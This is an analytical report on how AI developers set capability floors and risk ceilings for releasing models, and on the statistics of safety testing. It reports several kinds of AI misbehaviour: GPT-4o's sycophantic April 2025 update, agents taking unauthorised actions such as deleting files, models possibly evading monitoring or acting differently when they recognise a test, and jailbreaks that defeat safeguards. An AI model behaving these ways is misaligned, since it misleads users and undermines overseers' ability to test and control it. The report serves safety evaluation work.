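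OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra in September. On 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it was still working on a framework for this. This requirement would move part of the ceiling from release to training. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties and can differ from the Preparedness Framework on what counts as catastrophic.

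Anthropic's thresholds are harder to apply because the company itself has doubts about their wording. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic concedes that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic has treated models as past that threshold since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For novel weapons, it wrote that on a literal reading "many models already" give significant help, but that this reading misses the risks the company cares about. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not passed that threshold and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic was candid about this, but outsiders can't predict what the threshold will block if the company can set aside the literal wording when a model meets it.

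Google DeepMind's wording has a related problem, since a reader needs to know how much harm counts as severe and how the company estimates it. Its threshold is also hard to compare with OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would result. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but fall below Google DeepMind's if, for example, defenders had already fixed the flaws it was good at finding.

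xAI's limits leave much less to interpretation. Anyone with the same test and settings could check them. But they limit test results rather than the probability of harm, and a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases on MASK would pass.

In December 2025 SaferAI, the research group where Campos and Papadatos work, assessed twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, while a framework that adopted all the best practices already in use would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of numerical risk tolerances. SaferAI based the criteria on the kind of risk management it advocates, so the scores partly measure how far companies are from that approach. But the lack of numerical tolerances is plain from the policies themselves and doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria.

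### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two companies with different risk ceilings released models in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues describe how OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold and safeguards undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February. The researchers conclude that the companies responded differently because only one had a formal threshold.

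The main measure of capability here is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported six of ten for Mythos Preview, but had reported three earlier. With so few attempts, even the difference between two and six could be chance (Fisher exact test, two-sided p = 0.17), and both models completed an average of 22 steps. Mythos Preview may well have been the stronger attacker, but these results don't settle it. They do show that both models could sometimes finish an attack that no earlier model had completed.

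Anthropic had no formal threshold, but it restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI, which had one. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview from the start because of the model's hacking ability, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. This suggests that a developer can show restraint without a written ceiling. However, Anthropic's policy did not oblige it to make the same choice next time, when a rival might be ahead or the company might be short of money.

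Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger that would have applied to both companies. A model would require stronger safeguards if it could complete the simulated attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens at a rate distinguishable from zero. The fixed budget matters because success rises with computing, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau.

Their statistical rule is meant to avoid relying on one lucky run, but a single success is enough to trigger it. The rule applies when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard range for an uncertain success rate, is above zero, which happens whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25% at 95% confidence. The rule would also miss a model with a true success rate of 5% about 60% of the time, because the model would have no successes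 in ten attempts. A regulator could fix both problems by requiring more attempts and choosing a minimum rate above zero, but it would then have to defend that rate, which the researchers had hoped to avoid.

### When a rival releases first

Some developers allow themselves to loosen the ceiling in response to competitors. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards in an area if another company releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

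Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which depends on what a rival has released, this exception depends on Anthropic's competitive position, so it can apply before any rival has released a dangerous model.

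Meta's framework has no such clause, but Meta considers only dangers that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Because the comparison excludes other AI models, a rival's release doesn't by itself move Meta's ceiling. Meta also limits its security requirement for Critical models, whose weights it must protect only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to models rated High.

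The first argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to find software flaws, withholding a similar model prevents few attacks and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A company that stops while others continue may also lose the customers and staff that give it influence over the industry. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind wrote that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is also of little use, and stating the exception openly at least lets the public know what to expect.

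The first argument is persuasive only when the rival's model is a real substitute. A second model can add risk by being cheaper or easier to use, or by succeeding where the first fails. The rival might also withdraw its model or repair its safeguards, which would leave the second release as the main source of danger. OpenAI's conditions partly address this by requiring the company to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. But the company makes that judgement itself and stands to gain from a favourable answer.

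Small increases in risk also add up. If ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, together they raise it by five points. A developer that compares each release with the latest models on the market will never count that total. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later releases can't make that help look smaller. The competitor clause partly undoes this, because it allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for a model that is still High.

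OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could reduce its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. This would keep safeguards from falling indefinitely, but it would also give the least careful company, which may have no safety policy at all, a large influence on everyone's risk ceiling.

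A shared minimum would remove much of the reason for these clauses. Anterola and colleagues want common thresholds that outsiders can check, with each company free to be stricter. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна). Its proposal would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. Until most leading developers accept such a minimum, a company with a strict ceiling has to decide how much business it will give up to keep that ceiling.

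## Why passing one threshold is not enough

A dual-threshold release gate requires a model to meet both limits separately, so being very capable cannot make up for being somewhat dangerous. A company that treated the two limits as parts of one total could allow that trade, much as someone choosing a flat might accept higher rent to live closer to work.

### Weighted scores and fixed limits

Suppose a developer has three finished models and can release one. It wants at least 80 points on a test of useful work and will accept unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without being asked, in at most 2% of tasks. A manager instead proposes ranking the models by a single score, the points minus twice the percentage of tasks with unauthorised actions.

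| Model | Points | Unauthorised actions | Weighted score | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 5% | 85 | Fails the ceiling |
| Y | 82 | 1% | 80 | Passes |
| Z | 70 | 0.2% | 69.6 | Fails the floor |

X ranks first on the score, although it misbehaves two and a half times as often as the ceiling allows. It leads Y by 13 points before the deduction for misbehaviour, and its four extra percentage points of misbehaviour reduce that lead by only eight points. The gate releases only Y.

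Raising the weight to anything between 3.25 and 15 would make Y the winner, but the manager can find that range only by seeing these three models' results, and a fourth model can eliminate it. Suppose model W scores 100 points with unauthorised actions in 2.1% of tasks. Y beats W only if the weight is above about 16.4, and Y beats Z only if it is below 15, so no weight makes Y the winner. A score also always produces a winner, so if the developer had only X and Z, X would be chosen, while the gate would release neither.

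Limits are also easier to choose than weights. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues show this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) with a simulated hiring tool that predicts applicants' aptitude, on a scale from −3 to 3, from the quality of their CVs. Ordinary linear regression favoured one group of applicants over another, with a gap of 0.67 between the two groups' average errors. The researchers then added a penalty for the gap and looked for the weight that would bring it below 0.1. They found that a weight of about 4.9 was needed, but finding it took far more data than a real employer would have. An employer can understand a gap of 0.1 because it is in the same units as the predictions, whereas a weight of 4.9 has no meaning outside that problem. Someone still has to defend the 2% limit in the three-model example, but they can do so by discussing how often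 an agent may delete the wrong files.

### Why more capable models need better safeguards

The example treats usefulness and misbehaviour as separate facts about a model, but a model's danger often grows with its ability. In the earlier calculation that matched control indicators to risk indicators, h is the expected harm without safeguards, s is the share of that harm that safeguards stop, and r is the risk ceiling. Keeping h(1 − s) ≤ r requires s to be at least 1 − r/h. If h rises with capability, as assumed here, safeguards must stop a larger share of the harm for each more capable model.

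With r = 1, safeguards must stop 90% of the harm at h = 10 and 99% at h = 100, so the share they can let through falls from a tenth to a hundredth. If they stayed at 90%, the more capable model would leave a residual risk of 10, ten times the ceiling. Extra capability therefore can't make up for a shortfall in safety, and in this risk model it makes the shortfall larger.

Tighter safeguards can also push a model below the floor. Suppose X could get under the 2% ceiling only with a filter that also refused a fifth of legitimate tasks, spread evenly across the test. Its score would fall from 95 to 76, which is below the floor.

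The formula doesn't specify how fast h rises with capability, which is largely unknown. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. If defenders used a new model to repair software before attackers could exploit it, h might even fall. The safeguards don't have a fixed s either. A filter that stops 99% of clumsy attackers may stop a much smaller share of skilled ones, and a more capable model might be better at evading its own monitoring, so s could drop just as h rises. A single h also combines dangers that need different safeguards, since a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing to stop hacking. The formula is useful for showing which way the requirement moves, but a developer couldn't responsibly use it to set a target.

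### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how a model's popularity can lead to its release despite doubts about its behaviour. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

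The problem began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI then tried these versions on some of its users in live comparisons (A/B tests). Users preferred the answers of the clear winner, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although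 its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

HH did worse with the experts. Before a launch, OpenAI's specialists in model behaviour talk to the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it did too much to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, OpenAI had a warning before launch from the people best placed to give one. It released HH anyway because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

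The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints came quickly. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

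That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, OpenAI again accepted sycophancy, though less of it, in exchange for other benefits. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. GG may have contributed to more of them, but we can't tell from a collection of cases how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

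HH did not breach any limit that OpenAI had set. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the company had used its measures of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. Because OpenAI's ceiling did not cover flattery, the company weighed an expert's unease about HH's behaviour against favourable user metrics. That comparison was tilted towards release, since flattery registered as an improvement in those metrics.

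OpenAI first responded by trying to improve the measure, promising in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. Its fuller post of 2 May changed the launch rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, and OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an opt-in trial stage for some releases. The new rule gives the vibe check nearly a veto, but it states no limits, such as how much flattery is acceptable, so the people running the launch still have a lot of discretion.

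### Gates that run automatically

Some software automatically applies all the limits together, so nobody can trade one against another at the last minute. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever programmers merged a change into the main code, the gate tested the assistant on a set of questions and checked five measures.

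| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Test tasks that the assistant completes without a fault | At least 80% |
| Research conversations in which it keeps track of the context | At least 90% |
| Response time at the 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests that it passes | At least 95% |
| Answers requiring evidence in which it cites a source | At least 80% |

A version that met all five limits went ahead. The gate rejected any version with a score below 70% of its target and sent narrower failures to engineers for review.

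Over four weeks the gate approved 36 of 38 test runs and rejected two. Both rejected runs completed every task and passed 97% of the safety tests, but cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. A gate that checked only the average score would have approved both. Response time was acceptable in both runs, and they averaged 86.75% on the other four measures, above the 86.25% average of the minimums for those measures.

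The study is weaker evidence for the gate than its 38 runs might suggest. Maiorano found that removing the citation measure would have let both bad versions through, but that measure was also the only reason for calling them bad. No version failed on safety, and removing the safety measure changed no decisions, so the study can't show how the gate would treat a capable but unsafe version. The 70% rule also seems poorly suited to safety, because a version that failed a third of its safety tests, more than six times the permitted share, would go to engineers for review instead of being rejected automatically.

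The gate's verdicts didn't match human judgement well. Two people rated 60 answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of them. For the second person, that was no better than chance. This is partly because the gate had failed 16 of the 20 rejected answers for slowness, which a reader can't see. But an AI judge that reviewed the same answers also rejected 9 of the 40 that the gate had passed, for faults such as truncated replies and invented product features. These results come from one author's study of one system, using questions that the development team wrote.

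Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, put a similar rule into machine learning itself. The designer looks for an algorithm a that will

maximise f(a) subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f measures usefulness, D is the training data and a(D) is the system that the algorithm produces from it. The function g measures an undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The highest acceptable chance of producing a system that breaks this limit is δ. In the three-model example, g would be the rate of unauthorised actions minus 2%. A designer can impose several such limits at once.

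*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the UMass research group, describes a basic version that splits the data in two. The algorithm uses the first part to search for the most useful candidate that it expects to pass a safety test. It uses the second part to calculate an upper estimate of g that leaves a margin for sampling error. If that estimate is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", however useful the candidate is.

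Keeping the two sets of data apart is essential, because a candidate that the algorithm had tuned on the safety data would look safer than it was. Even with the data kept apart, the researchers found that the search tended to be overconfident when usefulness and safety conflicted, so they doubled the margin at that stage, which they call a hack. AI developers face the same temptation to tune on safety data, on a larger scale. A developer that keeps adjusting a failed model until it passes a familiar safety test is in effect training on the test.

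Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The software had to set insulin doses before meals without making low blood sugar more common, since severe cases can cause a coma or death. A standard algorithm whose objective included a penalty for low blood sugar still often proposed doses that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. It kept the existing treatment until the data gave enough confidence in an improvement, much as an AI developer can keep selling an old model when a new one fails the gate.

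The basic design sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer could add a minimum of 80 points by defining another g as 80 minus the model's points, so that any lower score would fail. A harder problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the guarantee covers only behaviour that someone has thought to measure. A Seldonian version of OpenAI's launch process would probably have released HH too, since nobody had defined a g for flattery. The guarantee also assumes that future use will resemble the data, which is easier to ensure for an insulin calculator than for a general-purpose model whose customers keep finding new uses for it.

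### The cost-benefit objection

A fixed limit will sometimes block a release that would do more good than harm. If two points per percentage point were the right exchange rate in the three-model example, X would be worth 85 and Y only 80, so the gate would leave the public worse off by releasing Y rather than X. W would be worth 95.8 at the same rate, but the gate rejects it for exceeding the ceiling by a tenth of a percentage point, even though harm doesn't jump at 2%. American drug regulators avoid this problem by tolerating more risk from a more beneficial drug. The limits may also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies mostly set capability thresholds by whether a model could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was.

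One reply is that the people who suffer the harm often don't share the gains. If X wipes a supplier's records while working for a customer, the supplier bears the loss, and a developer that counts only its own costs and revenue will ignore it. A regulator could correct this by doing a complete cost-benefit analysis, but even a complete one ignores who gains and who loses. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety has to be balanced against forgone benefits, but adds that society may also want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. Compensation could remove some of the unfairness when the loss is financial. It can't do much for someone who has died, and the victim of an AI-assisted crime may never find out which model the criminal used.

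Another reply is that some harm can't be undone. OpenAI could replace HH in about a day, but it couldn't have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that releasing such a model has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 500. The expected value is positive (9.9 − 5 = 4.9), so release looks better on a simple calculation. If a further test could reveal which outcome would follow, waiting for it would be worth 9.9 minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is then better unless that loss is more than 5. This is a sound argument for caution, but it is still a cost-benefit argument. It supports waiting when more information is on the way, and a fixed ceiling is a rather crude way to make a company wait.

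The reply about bias seems the most persuasive, because it applies even if cost-benefit analysis is right in principle. Just before a launch, the people comparing benefits with harms usually want the launch to happen. They also tend to have good figures for the benefits and only vague worries about the harms, as OpenAI did with HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that later, in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. One company's experience can't establish how common such bias is, but a limit chosen in advance is meant to withstand this kind of pressure.

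Older industries have a compromise that combines a fixed limit on risk with cost-benefit analysis below it. They require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that originated in a British workplace safety law of 1974. No benefit can justify a risk above the limit, and below it a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Y passes the gate with unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks, but the principle would still require its developer to make a cheap change that cut the rate to 0.5%. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation.

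This compromise would still block model W. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold should have to notify its board or ask a regulator for permission, instead of being refused automatically. A model like W could then be released, as long as someone who isn't trying to meet the launch date makes the decision.

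## How both thresholds are tested under uncertainty

The earlier example treated the three models' scores as exact. A real test gives an estimate, because it covers a sample of the tasks a model will be given after release, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. Model Y passed the gate with 82 points against a floor of 80, and unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks against a ceiling of 2%. A slightly worse model could have produced the same figures if the sampled tasks happened to be easy.

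A developer can allow for this by comparing each limit with a confidence bound instead of the score itself. The rule becomes

C_low ≥ c_min and R_high ≤ r_max

where C_low is a lower bound on useful capability and R_high an upper bound on residual risk, usually at 95% confidence. A method for calculating 95% upper bounds puts the bound below the true rate in at most one test in 20.

Suppose each of Y's points stands for 1% of tasks completed, and the developer ran 500 tasks. Y completed 410 of them and took unauthorised actions in five. The lower bound on its capability is then about 79% and the upper bound on its misbehaviour about 2.1%, so Y narrowly fails both limits. With the same percentages over 1,200 tasks, the bounds would be 80.1% and 1.6%, and Y would pass without being any better, because the larger sample reduces the uncertainty.

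The bounds allow only for chance. A benchmark with faulty tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, gives a wrong score however many tasks it contains.

### How many clean trials are enough

A test without a single violation doesn't show that the risk is zero. If a model breaks a rule in a share p of cases, it gets through n independent trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

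(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. About 300 clean trials support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 a claim that it is below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

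Small tests prove very little by this standard. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises a rule that trusts an AI agent to act unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so the rule can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Also, if a human reviewer rejected bad actions before they were counted, the clean run is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

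*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes something close to a dual-threshold gate for companies' own agents, requiring a 100% pass rate on safety rules and setting a separate threshold, such as 95%, for quality. The gate runs each test case only three to five times, and even five clean runs can't rule out a 45% failure rate on that case. Pooling many cases gives a tighter bound on the average failure rate, but the average can hide one case that fails often.

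A developer can also plan a test that allows one or two violations, if it runs more trials. The table shows how many trials each plan needs to support a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and how often each plan would block a model whose true rate is only 0.1%.

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance of blocking a model with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
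| 2 | 628 | 3% |

Allowing no violations requires the fewest trials, but it rejects about a quarter of models whose true violation rate is a tenth of the ceiling. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates a similar increase in trials as more failures are allowed. Its looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

All these figures assume independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting pages from the same bank statement as independent trials, and AI tests have the same problem when evaluators write many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1,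 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 158 independent ones.

Developers' reports don't always include the data needed for the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported worrying answers to four of 328 test prompts, which Kaur converts to a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were worrying. The rate per answer, which is the one that matters to users, is therefore unknown.

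Small failure rates also add up, as in the earlier example of the 100-step task. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that a 0.5% failure rate per action gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions. A developer therefore has to consider the expected number of tasks when choosing the ceiling on each task's failure rate.

### Testing several limits together

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved that a gate with several limits doesn't need stricter tests for each one if a product must pass every test, even though running more tests usually creates more chances of a mistake. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all the tests. A fabric that burns too easily passes the fire test at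 most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only lower its chance of being accepted.

Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test. If a developer tests each limit at the 5% level, a model that misses any limit has at most a 5% chance of being released. This bound holds even if the tests aren't independent, which matters because the same safeguards can affect both usefulness and risk. The chance of a wrong release gets close to 5% only for a model that barely misses one limit and easily meets the rest. A model exactly on both limits would pass two independent tests 0.25% of the time.

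The guarantee covers the decision, but not every number the developer might publish. A company that wants 95% confidence that all its published bounds are correct can divide the 5% error allowance among them, which is one of the methods recommended in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. With two bounds at 2.5% each, the number of clean trials needed for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 368.

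Requiring a model to pass every test blocks more good models. If a good model passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.9, it passes all five only 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a pass rate of about 98% on each test, which takes more data. Berger showed that, under certain conditions, no other rule with the same protection for the buyer rejects fewer good products, if only rules where a better result never turns a pass into a fail are considered. A developer that wants fewer wrongful blocks usually has to test more or accept a higher chance of releasing a bad model.

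Cancer researchers have used a test of this type since Bryant and Day published a design for it in 1995. *A stratified adaptive two-stage design with co-primary endpoints* (Cabarrou, Leconte and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Researchers treat a first group of patients and stop if too few respond or too many suffer toxic effects. Otherwise they treat a second group, and they call the treatment promising only if enough patients across both groups respond and few enough suffer toxic effects.

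The design requires researchers to specify an acceptable and an unacceptable rate for each outcome. *CD19 CAR-T cells for treatment-refractory autoimmune diseases*, a trial of engineered immune cells, set the acceptable rate of toxicity at 20% and the unacceptable rate at 50%. For response to treatment, 60% was acceptable and 30% was unacceptable. The researchers planned for eight patients and then 16 more, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the treatment and an 80% chance of recognising a good one. So few patients could be enough only because the acceptable and unacceptable rates were far apart for each outcome.

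An AI developer could do the same by setting a ceiling of 1% and requiring that a model with a true rate of 0.1% pass at least 90% of the time. The 473-trial plan in the table above would meet both requirements. The developer could also use the early stop to reject a model that does badly in the first hundred tasks, because stopping early to reject a model can't let a bad one through.

### Retesting until a pass

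The 5% limit applies to one attempt. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This can happen without anyone intending it, because a team might correct a prompt, change a setting or try a newer version of the model, and each new run is another chance to pass by luck.

Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials, sees one violation and continues to 473, the number of trials that allows one violation. A model with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

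A developer can fix the number of attempts in advance and split the 5% error allowance among them. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, each attempt needs 528 clean trials to support a rate below 1%. This works, but it requires many trials, and a team that uses up its ten attempts has to stop.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers haven't seen before. The bound is designed to hold at every point in the test at once, so a developer can check it after every trial and stop as soon as the result looks good without making it invalid. It is based on a method for estimating how many species remain undiscovered. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more to find.

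On records of real coding agents at work, the new bound was tighter than the traditional species estimate, even when that estimate was not corrected for repeated checking and so was valid for only one check. Li and colleagues also extend the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use and to cheap automated judges that sometimes mislabel failures.

This bound would not be enough for a risk ceiling by itself. It leaves out failures testers have already seen, on the assumption that developers can repair or plan for them, so a model that often deletes files in a familiar way could still do well on it. Someone also has to decide when two failures are of the same kind, and broad categories make the search for failures look complete sooner.

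Retesting is easiest to control if everyone knows the rules beforehand. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want experts to settle thresholds while they design a test rather than debate them once results arrive. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that some developers write down their methods and scoring rules in advance, but that this can be undesirable because flaws in a test often appear only when it is running. This is a fair objection to a plan that nobody may change, but a weaker one if developers can change the plan as long as they record each change and repeat the test on fresh tasks.

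### Which version to test

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. The gate needs tests of more than one version because the developer has to know both what users will normally receive and what the model could do for someone who bypasses the safeguards.

| What the test decides | Version to test | What must be established |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model meets the capability floor | Final model, safeguards on | Useful performance is at least this high |
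| Whether it has crossed a capability threshold | Final model or a close copy, with refusals reduced | Dangerous ability is no higher than this |
| Whether it stays under the risk ceiling | Final model, safeguards on and under attack | Residual risk is no higher than this |

Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for the second of these tests. Ordinary safety training hides abilities that an attacker can often recover with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or cheap retraining. Evaluators who tested only the ordinary version could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

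Testing an early snapshot, a copy saved during training, gives the developer more time. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessing a model near a threshold can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the findings are worrying. Some developers are trying to test a snapshot and then check with automated measures that later training hasn't changed the model too much. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. An early test is useful as a warning, but the developer should repeat the decisive tests on the model it will release.

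Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Poor prompts or missing tools lower scores on every test, which leads a developer to hold back a good model at the capability floor and makes a model look safer than it is in a test for dangerous abilities. Testers therefore need to try hardest on the tests for dangerous abilities, where their employer would prefer a low score.

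The Forum advises matching that effort to the money and skill of likely attackers. It also suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid for only a limited time, since outsiders often find new ways to use a model soon after its release. A 95% bound doesn't include this margin. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

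### Harms too rare to sample

Sampling works well for common failures. Kaur compared eight public test suites and found that seven had enough prompts to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, if the prompts were independent and none produced a harmful answer, but no suite had enough to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

The disasters that safety frameworks cover may be much rarer. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without harm. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum and compares two possible models, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without harm can't halve the odds that the developer has the riskier model.

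A skilled search can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.1% and the acceptable model's were 0.05%. But if the team would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

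These percentages are illustrative. To estimate the real ones, testers would have to run the same attack against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur says developers almost never report the result of doing so. An attack in which each prompt builds on the last counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Kaur works at the research lab of a security firm that may have an interest in selling better attacks, but the calculation doesn't depend on who does it.

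An answer to a prompt is only one step towards a disaster, and better attacks don't change that. Testers can count how often a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but not how often that advice leads to an epidemic.

Developers test models on steps that an attacker would have to complete. The Forum describes "bottleneck" tests, which check whether a model can supply a skill that novices lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. If it can't, the developer may conclude that the obstacle remains. Threat simulations cover more of the process. For example, researchers ask novices to carry out a harmless version of a biological task, some with the model and some with ordinary online resources, and compare their success.

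Bottleneck tests can mislead if experts have picked the wrong obstacle, or if an attacker combines two models with different strengths. Simulations are more realistic but expensive, and a small one can miss a real effect. The Forum concedes that researchers have no agreed method for turning even good simulation results into a probability of harm. R_high therefore depends on expert judgement, which the developer has to defend in something like a safety case.

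### Inconclusive results

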